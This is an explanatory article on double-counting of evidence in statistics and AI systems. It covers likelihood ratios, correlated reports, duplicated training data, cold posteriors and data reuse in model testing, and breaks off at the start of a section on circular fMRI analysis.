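# Double-counting of evidence in statistical models and AI systems

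## What it means to count evidence twice

Double-counting of evidence is the error of giving weight to the same information more than once, as if each appearance were independent. A person makes this error when two friends repeat the same radio forecast and the person treats them as two forecasters. Statistical models can make it when a dataset contains duplicate records, and AI systems can make it when they pool documents or agents' answers that all derive from one original. The usual result is overconfidence, meaning more stated certainty than accuracy warrants. The conclusion may still be correct, and often it does not change, which is partly why people miss the error.

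Probability theory provides a way to measure how much any report should count, which we need before we can say how much a repeated one should.

### How a report changes a belief

Take a hypothesis that is either true or false, and some evidence bearing on it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence was equally likely either way and has no weight. The ratio acts on odds: a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 2/3 is odds of 2. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

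odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, illustrated the likelihood ratio with a die that is either fair or loaded to land on 6 a third of the time. Each 6 has a ratio of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of loading, and any other face has a ratio of (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5. Someone who starts at even odds and sees two 6s and then a 3 ends with odds of 2 × 2 × 4/5 = 3.2 to 1 that the die is loaded, a probability of about 76%.

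Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Alan Turing used this method as a wartime codebreaker. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalled that Turing measured the logarithm of the ratio in "bans", with one ban for a factor of ten, and "decibans", each a tenth of a ban. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, thought a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect. On this scale, the log-odds of a hypothesis are a running total, and each new item of evidence adds the logarithm of its ratio, which can be positive or negative.

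Simple addition requires the items of evidence to be independent of one another both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. This condition, called conditional independence, means that once the truth is fixed, knowing one report's error doesn't help predict another's. The reports can still be related. Two good thermometers nearly always agree because both follow the temperature, and this agreement is harmless unless they also tend to be wrong together.

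The condition usually holds only when both the hypothesis and its negation are fully specified, as Good noted. If "loaded" could mean any degree of loading, the first few throws are evidence of how heavily the die is loaded, so they change what we should expect of the next throw even if we already know the die is loaded.

### Copies and independent reports

Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, and a certain kind of report is right 70% of the time whether the hypothesis is true or false. One report in favour has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so it raises the odds to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 0.70. A second, independent report in favour multiplies the odds by 2.33 again, to 5.44, and the probability rises to 0.845. A third brings the odds to 12.7 and the probability to 0.927. Each report adds the same 3.7 decibans, although the probability rises by less each time.

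Now suppose the second report is a copy of the first. The correct likelihood ratio for a second report is its probability given the first report and a true hypothesis, divided by its probability given the first report and a false hypothesis. For an independent report, this ratio is 0.7/0.3, as before. For a copy it is 1/1, because a copy matches the first report whether or not the hypothesis is true. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the copy adds nothing to the log odds, and the probability stays at 0.70 no matter how many copies there are.

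A reader who treats ten copies of a report as ten independent reports raises 2.33 to the tenth power and gets odds of about 4,800 to 1, or a probability of 99.98%, but is still wrong three times in ten.

Copies of the same evidence need not look alike. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, describes three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three give different, detailed arguments ultimately drawn from a single credit-rating report. The vote is three to nil in both versions. A report that adds nothing to an earlier one is a copy in the relevant sense, even if it is reworded, translated or argued differently. Bara also proves that the content of reports is not, in general, enough to tell these situations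 apart.

### Reports that share a source

Most real cases fall between an exact copy and an independent report. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs indicators of consciousness in AI systems, borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. If he had bought two different newspapers that relied on the same wire-service report, the second would have added some evidence, though less than a paper with its own reporter at the scene. The second newsroom might have caught the first's misreading of the wire report, but neither could have caught a mistake in the report itself.

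*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives a numerical example of this kind of case. Two friends each say that there will be a storm tomorrow, and each relies on a weather report that is right 80% of the time. The listener initially thinks a storm is 50% likely. The first friend's statement raises that to 68%. The second friend's statement raises it to 82% if the friends heard different weather reports, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

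These figures assume that each friend relays the forecast correctly 80% of the time. When both friends heard the same forecast, the second friend's report still adds some evidence, because it makes it likelier that the forecast really did predict a storm. On the log-odds scale, it adds a little over half as much as the first report. A thousand friends who all heard the same broadcast could make the listener certain of what the forecaster said, but the forecaster is right only 80% of the time, so the listener's belief in a storm can never pass 80%.

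For numerical estimates the same idea gives an exact formula, which Bara derives as follows. A source measures some true quantity with an error whose variance is σ². Then m readers each extract a figure from that source, and each adds a separate reading error with variance ν². Any one report therefore has total error variance v = σ² + ν². Averaging the m reports shrinks the reading errors, because they are independent of one another, but leaves the source's error untouched, because every report contains it:

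variance of the average = σ² + ν²/m

Let ρ be the error correlation between any two reports. Here it equals σ²/(σ² + ν²), the fraction of each report's error variance that comes from the shared source. Substituting ρv for σ² and (1−ρ)v for ν² gives

variance of the average = v × [1 + ρ(m−1)]/m

The average of n fully independent reports of the same quality would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of reports:

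n = m/[1 + ρ(m−1)]

The effective number of independent reports is m when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1, where the reports are pure copies. At ρ = 0.3, ten reports count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 it never exceeds about 3.3.

| Reports in hand | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
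| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 |

The column for ρ = 0.1 is perhaps the most surprising, because a hundred reports provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones, even though a correlation that small would be easy to ignore.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, focusing mainly on normally distributed errors. Survey statisticians already had a version of the formula for samples in which people from the same household or district resemble one another.

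The reports may share more than a source. Readers with the same training or habits tend to misread a document in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove this shared error either. It belongs with σ² in the sum, so it raises ρ and lowers the ceiling.

The formula is exact when errors follow the normal distribution, have equal variances and are all equally correlated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the equivalent values for yes/no reports that are each right 65% of the time. When the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source is 0.3, the second agreeing report adds 0.527 of an independent report and the third adds 0.176. Three agreeing reports are then worth 1.702 independent reports, where the formula gives 1.875. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 1.274 and 1.364. The formula therefore overstates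 the value of three reports by 7 to 10% in these cases, a small error compared with counting them as three independent reports.

They also calculated that when a source's three reports split two against one, the source is worth exactly one report at every level of dependence short of complete copying. In that set-up, the reports need a discount only when all three agree.

Dependence can also make evidence more informative. If one instrument tends to read high when another reads low, their errors partly cancel, and the pair provides more information than two independent instruments would. Pilditch and colleagues describe another case, from the philosophy of science, involving repeated tests with a device of unknown reliability. Other things being equal, positive results from two different devices are more convincing than repeated positive results from one. But repeated positive results from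 one device also raise confidence that it is producing more than noise, which makes each result stronger evidence. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the device seemed at the start.

### What processing can and cannot add

The ceiling in the shared-source case is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a general theorem of information theory. If an output depends on the state of the world only through the evidence, it carries, on average, at most as much information about the world as the evidence did. Bara calls this the "no-minting" principle. It also applies to any number of outputs taken together, so a thousand summaries, translations and critiques of a document cannot jointly contain more information about the world than the document does.

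Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the inequality to scientific results made with generative AI, such as pictures that a model reconstructs from brain recordings to show what a person is seeing. All the information about what the person is seeing comes from the recording. Making the picture sharper may make it more convincing, but it adds no information. Having a generative system grade the picture adds none either, provided that the grader has nothing else to go on.

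That proviso matters because a translator who knows the subject and silently corrects a misprint adds information from memory. Bara points out that a language model told only to paraphrase might do the same with facts it learned in training. The inequality still holds in such cases, provided that the translator's memory or the model's training is counted as a second source.

Rereading a document can also add information, because the theorem bounds the total that can be learned from it and a first reading rarely reaches that bound. A doctor who goes back to a long medical file may find a drug interaction missed the first time, and a second analyst may catch the first analyst's arithmetic error. The derivation above already includes these gains in the shrinking term ν²/m. The doctor double-counts when also treating what the second reading merely found again as new support for the diagnosis,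 because a rereading adds only what was not already known about the file.

### Measuring the damage

A reader who counts copies as independent will state the wrong probabilities. In the 70% example, the reader still chooses the same answer and is still right 70% of the time, so a test of accuracy doesn't detect the error.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A reader who hears one report twice and counts it as two independent reports states 84.5% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a calibration error of more than fourteen points.

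The Brier score puts a price on this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over many cases. Lower is better. Shao and colleagues make use of the fact that the expected score splits into two parts. If b is the correct probability given the evidence and q is the stated one, the expected score is

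b(1−b) + (q−b)²

The first part is the risk that nobody with this evidence could avoid. For a report that is right 70% of the time, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second part is the penalty for stating a value other than b.

| Copies counted as independent reports | Stated probability | How often right | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 70% | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 70% | 0.231 |
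| 3 | 0.927 | 70% | 0.262 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 70% | 0.300 |

A person who ignored every report and always said 50% would score 0.25, so three copies are enough to make the double-counter do worse, by this measure, than someone with no evidence.

For numerical estimates, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. In the earlier example of ten reports with ρ = 0.3, a reader who ignores the correlation and one who accounts for it both take the average as their estimate. But the reader who ignores it divides the variance by 10 instead of 2.7, so the stated 95% interval is about half as wide as it should be and contains the true value only about 69% of the time.

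Treating correlated reports as independent causes a larger error with each additional report. In a simulation by Bara with a single shared source and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the coverage of intervals that assumed independence fell from 94.9% with one report to 38.1% with 32. Coverage stayed at about 95% when the calculation used the correct correlation. Because the simulation assumes the dependence, it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how strongly reports depend on one another in practice.

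### Growing surer by rehearsing

One person can double-count evidence without a computer. Suppose a factory manager has three independent reasons to blame a supplier for a run of faulty parts, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, these bring the manager to 8 to 1. A colleague then raises a point against the theory with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, which should lower the odds to 4 to 1. But the manager goes over the three reasons again, notes that three outweigh one, and feels that the theory has survived a challenge.

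In effect, the manager has multiplied by 8 a second time, so the odds go from 8 to 8 × 8 × 1/2 = 32. A second objection of the same strength takes them to 128, and a third to 512, a probability of 99.8%. Each objection should have lowered the odds instead, to 4, then 2, then 1, which is a probability of 50%.

Counting all the evidence twice is less harmful than counting only one side twice. Doubling all the evidence doubles the log-odds, which exaggerates confidence but doesn't change which side is favoured, and a belief at 50% stays there. Counting only one side again can move a belief in the opposite direction from the evidence. It is fine to review old reasons to remember them or to check whether a new fact undermines one of them, but it is a mistake to adjust the odds for them again.

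People may fail to discount repeated evidence even when they recognise the repetition. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people online a medical case and a criminal one. In the medical case, two doctors diagnose a malignant tumour that had a prior probability of 10%. A senior doctor is right 19 times in 20, a likelihood ratio of 19, and a novice 4 times in 5, a ratio of 4. If the two judge independently, the probability of a tumour rises to 89%. If the novice only repeats the senior doctor's judgement, it should rise to just 68%. Some participants learned that the second doctor had read the first one's report, and others that the second doctor had not. Participants recognised the dependence when asked directly, but it had no overall effect on their probability estimates. Those who saw a strong dependence did, however, treat the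 second report as more redundant.

This study is small and uses two invented cases, and the right discount was debatable. The second doctor did examine the patient, so participants had to guess how much the first report had influenced the second opinion. The researchers also asked for the separate probabilities needed to compute a discount, and those answers did not imply one either. So at least some participants may have understood that one report relied on the other without connecting this to how much weight the second report deserved.

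## Statistical models that treat repeated data as new data

Suppose a coin is tossed ten times and lands heads seven times. Let p be the coin's long-run rate of heads, and assume every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, which statisticians call a flat prior. The likelihood is the probability of these tosses for a given p, here p⁷(1−p)³. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and describes how plausible each value of p is after the tosses. Here it is the Beta(8,4) distribution, with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.131.

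Suppose someone enters the same ten tosses into the spreadsheet three times. The software counts 21 heads in 30 tosses and returns Beta(22,10), with a standard deviation of 0.081. The estimate looks much more precise, even though there are no new tosses.

The likelihood of the tripled data is p²¹(1−p)⁹, which is the original likelihood cubed. Entering any dataset m times raises its likelihood to the power m:

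posterior ∝ prior × (likelihood)^m

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Taking logs turns the power m into a multiplier, so each observation gets m times its proper weight. The likelihood still peaks at 0.7, but the posterior narrows around that peak, with its width roughly proportional to 1/√m.

| Times the ten tosses are entered | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that the coin favours heads |
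|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(8,4) | 0.667 | 0.131 | 88.7% |
| 3 | Beta(22,10) | 0.688 | 0.081 | 98.5% |
| 10 | Beta(71,31) | 0.696 | 0.045 | over 99.99% |

Few people would enter a dataset ten times without noticing. The same excess weight usually arises in ways that are harder to see.

### Many measurements of few subjects

A researcher gives a drug to five mice and a placebo to five others, then measures 40 nerve cells in each mouse, for 200 cells per group. Cells from the same mouse resemble one another because they share its genes, its age and the day of its surgery. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the effective-number formula gives 40 cells from one mouse as equivalent to about 3.1 independent cells, and the 200 cells in each group as equivalent to about 16. If the drug does nothing, a standard test that treats every cell as independent would give a false alarm nearly 60%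 of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. The limit on correlated reports applies to cells from the same mouse, even though they aren't exact copies of one another. At this correlation, five mice can never provide more information than about 17 independent cells, but adding mice would raise that limit. The simplest fix is to average the cells within each mouse, then compare the five averages in one group with the five in the other. A multilevel model, which estimates the variation between mice separately from the variation within them, gives similar results and handles unequal numbers of cells better.

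Published data can also contain literal copies. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, reanalysed a brain-imaging study and found that one subject was a duplicate of another. Removing the duplicate made no visible difference, because the analysis had already put a probability of 1.00 on one answer about where sound signals enter a network of brain regions. That certainty was still unwarranted, because some random resamples of the remaining 25 subjects gave equally conclusive support to a rival answer. The researchers traced such instability to the models under comparison, which can describe the data in very different ways or underestimate their variability. So an overconfident result doesn't prove that anyone has counted evidence twice.

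### Features that overlap

A naive Bayes classifier sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, by multiplying one likelihood for each feature of the item. It is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent given the class.

Suppose that the words "lottery" and "winner" always appear together, and that each has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of spam. The sender's address has a ratio of 1/5, which is evidence against spam. Starting from even odds, the correct odds of spam are 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, a probability of 37.5%. A naive Bayes classifier treats the two words as independent and calculates 3 × 3 × 1/5 = 1.8, or 64%, so a legitimate message goes into the spam folder. The error changes the decision because the classifier double-counts only the evidence for spam.

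Pathfinder, an early program for diagnosing 51 diseases of the lymph nodes, had a milder version of this problem. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), a study that dates from the 1980s, tested ways of calculating probabilities in the program. Pathfinder's designers knew that overlapping features were a danger and had merged the most obvious ones. For example, they combined the extent and pattern of dead tissue into a single feature with four possible values.

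An expert then scored the program's probabilities from 0 to 10 on 24 cases. Naive Bayes averaged 8.5, the best of the three methods. In five cases, however, the expert preferred a rival method, and Heckerman concluded that subtler overlaps had led naive Bayes to overcount the evidence and concentrate too much probability on too few diseases. The rival also overcounted, but a second false assumption flattened its probabilities and partly cancelled the error. Both methods chose the diagnosis implied by the expert's own probabilities in 17 of the 24 cases, so the difference was in their confidence. Five cases judged by one expert are weak evidence, and Heckerman's explanation is an inference, but the pattern is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

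The third method averaged 0.03 out of 10. One fault was that it included each disease's prior probability in the weight of every observation, so it counted the prior twenty times for a patient with twenty findings. Heckerman suspected that the method's inability to rule out a disease lowered its score more.

### Priors built from the data

A prior should describe what the analyst knew before seeing the data. If the analyst uses the coin's posterior, Beta(8,4), as a new prior and updates it on the same ten tosses, the result is Beta(15,7), as if each toss had been counted twice.

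Empirical Bayes is a respectable method that also reuses data, but to a smaller extent. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the surgical death rate at each of 200 hospitals. The analyst can estimate a prior from the spread of rates across all the hospitals and apply it to each one, which pulls extreme figures from small hospitals towards the average. Each hospital's record helps to form the prior and is used again in the likelihood, so it counts slightly more than once. The benefit usually outweighs this double-counting, because the other 199 hospitals provide real evidence about which rates are plausible.

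Using the same data to estimate the prior and then update it causes more trouble as the number of hospitals falls. With a single coin that lands heads in seven of ten tosses, the prior that makes this result most probable puts all its weight on p = 0.7, so the posterior has an absurd standard deviation of zero. Empirical Bayes also usually treats the estimated prior as exact, which understates uncertainty further. A hierarchical model avoids both problems by putting a prior on the prior's parameters and updating everything together, so that each record is used only once.

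Comparing hypotheses is a more disputed case. The usual Bayesian measure, the Bayes factor, is the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the data, with each probability averaged over that hypothesis's prior. A fair coin gives our sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024, and a coin of unknown bias, with a flat prior, gives it an average probability of 1/1320. The Bayes factor therefore favours the fair coin by about 1.3 to 1.

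In 1991 the statistician Murray Aitkin proposed averaging over the posterior instead of the prior, and called the result a posterior Bayes factor. The average for a hypothesis becomes

∫ (likelihood)² × prior / ∫ likelihood × prior

The likelihood appears squared because the data are used twice, first to form the posterior and then to score it. For our coin, the unknown-bias hypothesis now scores about 1/617, which reverses the result to about 1.7 to 1 against the fair coin. Aitkin was addressing a real problem, since an ordinary Bayes factor can depend heavily on how widely the prior spreads, even when there is plenty of data. The posterior version depends on this much less, but it gives a flexible hypothesis credit for predicting data to which it has already been fitted.

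### Why a second update should change nothing

Holcblat and Grønneberg (2018) show in *On Econometric Inference and Multiple Use of the Same Data* that a second update on the same data leaves the posterior unchanged when Bayes' rule is applied in full. The likelihood in the first update is the probability of the data given the parameter. In the second update, it is the probability of the data given the parameter and those same data, which is 1 for every parameter value. A copied report likewise has a likelihood ratio of 1. The coin's posterior should therefore stay at Beta(8,4) however often the same tosses are entered. The software reaches Beta(22,10) only because it uses the first update's likelihood every time.

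This mistake happens in practice partly because software normally keeps no record of which observations have already shaped the prior. It simply multiplies the likelihoods of the rows it receives. To avoid the mistake, it would need provenance, a record of where each piece of evidence came from.

Another reason is that people can't fully describe what they already know. Holcblat and Grønneberg point out that economists reuse the same few databases of company accounts, share prices and national statistics, and that earlier results suggest the hypotheses for later studies. An American economist who studies the US economy has also lived through some of the period the data cover. Nobody could write down the right probabilities given all of that. They quote the statistician James Berger, who conceded that in strict logic the objection to data-dependent priors "cannot be refuted".

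They propose making statements about the average that a fresh, independent dataset of the same size would have. Looking at the existing data helps to approximate how that average would vary, but doesn't change the variation itself. This lets analysts interpret an interval from data they have already examined, but gives them no reason to narrow it each time they look.

### Cold posteriors

Giving the data extra weight seems to help Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary neural network has a single setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a Bayesian one has a probability distribution over possible settings and averages its predictions over them. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks often predict better when researchers sharpen this distribution, the posterior, by raising it to the power 1/T for some "temperature" T below 1. They called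 the sharpened distribution a cold posterior.

At T = 1 this is ordinary Bayes. At T = 1/3, with a flat prior, it is the same calculation as entering the coin data three times. This was a puzzle, because if the model is right then the correct posterior should give the best predictions. (Some researchers apply the power to the likelihood alone, and others to the prior as well. With the usual bell-shaped prior, the two differ only in how wide the prior is.)

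The extra power can also represent a change in the assumed noise. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that, for measurements with normally distributed noise of variance σ², raising the likelihood to the power 1/T gives exactly the posterior of a model with noise variance Tσ². So a temperature of 1/3 can mean that each measurement counts three times, or that the noise variance is a third of what the analyst first assumed. Cooling double-counts the data if the original noise variance was correct, but fixes the model if that variance was three times too high. We therefore need to know what, if anything, was wrong with the original model, and there are several possible faults.

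One possible explanation for cold posteriors is the way people build image datasets. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, considers a picture that enters the dataset only if S people independently give it the same label. The probability that all of them say "cat" is the probability that one does, raised to the power S. The dataset records one label instead of S, so on this account, lowering the temperature to about 1/S corrects an undercount of the evidence.

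Aitchison tested the idea on images that each had about 50 human labels. A network trained on one label per image benefited strongly from cooling, but the benefit almost disappeared when training used all the labels. On galaxy images, cooling cut the error rate to about a third for the images where labellers agreed most, but changed it by only about 20% for images chosen at random.

Agreement between labellers probably explains part of the effect, but it can't easily explain all of it. Some benefit remained even for the random galaxy images. Labellers who find the same pictures confusing are not independent, so S labels may provide less evidence than S independent ones. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) found that the best temperature on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 0.001, which would correspond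 to a thousand independent labellers per picture. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that colder posteriors also help networks that learn to play simple video games, a task that involves no labelling.

A second candidate is data augmentation, which means training on altered versions of each picture, such as flipped or cropped ones. The training program typically picks one version at random at each step. If there are K versions, each gets 1/K of the picture's weight, so together they count as one picture. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes this as undercounting the data, which a cold posterior can offset.

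But a temperature of 1/K, which gives every version full weight, can easily overcount the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the "altered" versions are all identical. The likelihood is then raised to the power K although there is no new information, which repeats the spreadsheet error. Full weight is correct only if the network's predictions for the different versions are completely independent. Real flips and crops fall between these two extremes, and all versions of a picture share one label, so a labelling mistake affects every one of them. A cold posterior could therefore double-count evidence in this case.

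Experiments on augmentation have produced conflicting results. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, who calculated the posterior with a slow but more accurate method and found no benefit from cooling once they turned augmentation off. But in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built several models that handle augmentation in a principled way. Cooling still helped, so incorrect weights for augmented pictures can't be the whole explanation.

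The third candidate is that the standard model assumes too much label noise, meaning too many wrong or arbitrary labels. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with 100 possible classes. If all combinations of class probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, then one observed label leaves the model only about 2% confident in that label, even for the very picture it came with. At T = 0.01 the confidence is 50.5%, the same as if the model had seen the label a hundred times. (A real network's prior is not flat in this way, so the actual figures differ.)

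They then built a model with an explicit setting for label noise and set it to assume that the labels were almost always right. On CIFAR-10, this model did about as well at T = 1 as at any colder temperature. I find this hard to reconcile with the idea that cooling works by double-counting, because the model got the same improvement from an assumption about the labels while counting each label once. Aitchison's results are also hard to reconcile with that idea, because adding random errors to the labels shrank the benefit of cooling and eventually reversed it.

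Finally, nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large network, so cooling may be compensating for errors in the approximation. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximation methods and four types of prior on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The type of prior made little difference. Methods that approximate the posterior with a simple bell-shaped distribution benefited clearly from cooling, while methods that train several networks and push them apart benefited much less and generally predicted better anyway. Earlier work cited in the paper found that some of the simple approximations overstate the spread of predictions, which cooling partly corrects.

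*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) set out several of these explanations as separate hypotheses, and later evidence suggests that more than one contributes. Most of them describe cooling as a repair to a faulty model. But better predictions alone can't show that a particular temperature is right. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that, under certain conditions including a large sample, tempering doesn't affect predictive performance. The coin example shows why, since tripling the data moves the predicted chance of heads only from 0.667 to 0.688 but reduces the stated uncertainty about p by more than a third.

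### Repeated text in language-model training

Training a language model adjusts its weights to make the training text more probable. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the sum of the negative log probabilities of all the documents. A document that appears m times therefore counts m times in the loss, which is equivalent to raising its likelihood to the power m.

Treating repeated text as new data can make sense when a model's task is to predict text, because a sentence that appears on many web pages is more likely to appear on the next one. It becomes a mistake when people use the model to find out what is true, because a thousand reprints of a press release are no better evidence of what happened than one.

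Uneven repetition can also make training less efficient. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that was always 10% repeated documents, but varied how many times each of those documents appeared. The models did worst at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, this was somewhere above a hundred repeats, and it did only as well as a model trained without repeats using two-thirds as much computation. A simple linear regression with duplicate rows showed the same pattern, so the cause need not be specific to language models.

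Repeating every document equally does less harm. Earlier work that Chudnovsky and colleagues cite found that up to about four passes through a whole training set did almost no harm. Extra passes keep the documents in the same proportions, and the model may learn information that it missed on the first pass.

Developers remove many duplicates before training, but keeping exactly one copy of everything may not be best. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared several rules for removing repeated passages from a collection of web text. Models trained on the original collection averaged 51.89 on a set of benchmarks. Keeping one copy of each repeated passage raised the average to 52.14, and a rule that took account of a passage's frequency and length raised it to 52.90. The differences are small, but they fit the idea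 that frequency can be useful information for a model that predicts text.

It is also unclear what should count as a duplicate. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a document and its translation would each change a model's weights. In weaker models, the similarity between these changes depended mostly on surface features such as language and capital letters. In more capable models, the two texts pushed the weights in similar directions, so the translation acted more like an exact copy.

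They derive a version of the effective-number formula for this situation. If n documents express K equally common meanings, the effective number of documents is

n/[1 + ρ(n−1)/K]

where ρ is now the similarity between the changes produced by two wordings of the same meaning. A million documents that express 100,000 meanings are worth about 500,000 independent ones at ρ = 0.1, but only about 167,000 at ρ = 0.5. The same text can therefore contain less independent material for a stronger model. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to test this directly with reworded text, so their training experiments used exact repeats instead.

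### Repeated false claims

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when the repeated text is false. They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts. For each fact, they chose one plausible false claim, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck, and presented it in the styles of encyclopaedias, news reports, forum posts and other writing.

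| Share of training texts with the false answer | Share of responses that gave the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

The share of unclear responses changed little, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one. The false texts about a given fact varied in style but all came from a single invented answer, so they were copies. But the test was unusually harsh, because the further training contained only texts about these facts, and in the most extreme version none of those texts gave the right answer. The experiment also did not compare the copies with false claims from independent sources, so it shows the effect of frequency but not whether the models can discount copies.

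The consistency of false data affects what a model learns, as does its frequency. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models showed no preference for the correct ones. When the incorrect solutions made up 60% of the solutions, the models gave them the higher probability in 72% of pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. At 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

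Random errors had less influence than consistent ones. With equal numbers of correct and randomly incorrect solutions, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59% of the probability, where matching their frequency would have given 50%. This difference matters for double-counting because independent mistakes tend to differ, while copies of one mistake agree. The models partly discounted scattered mistakes but usually did not discount consistent ones. The exception was a false rule of a different design, to which the models gave slightly less probability than the truth. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

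Repetition can also affect a model's answers without any further training. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, also gave repeated statements higher truth ratings. Repetition did not significantly change its ratings of how interesting or important the statements were. That model is no longer available, and newer ones may respond differently.

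## Data used both to build a model and to test it

Researchers also double-count evidence when they use the same data to build a model and to test it. They kept the model partly because it fit those data, so some of the good fit was bound to appear, and the evidence that the model works looks stronger than it is.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 rules for predicting whether a share price will rise or fall each day. All of them are useless, so each has a 50% chance of being right on any given day. The analyst tries every rule on the same 100 days and keeps the one with the most correct predictions.

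Each rule's true accuracy is 50%, and its score on those days differs from that only by luck. The standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so most rules score between 40% and 60%. But if the rules guess independently, the best of the 1,000 will score about 66% on average. A single useless rule would score that high less than once in a thousand tries, so anyone who saw only the winner would find it convincing. The winner's expected score on 100 new days is 50%, because its luck on the old days doesn't carry over.

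Picking the highest score selects for both skill and luck. If some rules had real skill, the winner would probably be one of the better ones, but its score would still tend to overstate its accuracy. Over 100 days, the best of 10 useless rules averages about 58%, and the best of 10,000 about 69%. For K rules and n days, the winner's expected luck is at most √(ln K/(2n)), so it grows slowly with the number of rules and shrinks as the sample grows. Over 10,000 days, the best of 1,000 useless rules would average only 51.6%.

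Adjusting a model's parameters has the same effect as choosing from a list, because every setting is another candidate.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means using some of the days to choose the rule and the others to score only that rule. This leaves less data for each step. Cross-validation reduces this problem by dividing the data into, say, five parts, building the model on four and testing it on the fifth, then rotating until every part has served as the test. The five scores are not independent, however, because any two of the models share three-quarters of their training data.

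Cross-fitting applies the same rotation to estimates. To measure a drug's effect, a researcher might need a model that predicts, from age and health, how patients would recover without the drug. The researcher builds this model on half the patients and uses it to adjust the results of the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates, so no model adjusts the results it was built from.

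### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Splitting the data works only if every model-building step that uses the outcomes leaves out the test data. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers often pick out the voxels that respond to a task and study those in detail. Using the same recordings to pick the voxels and to study them is called circular analysis, or "double dipping".

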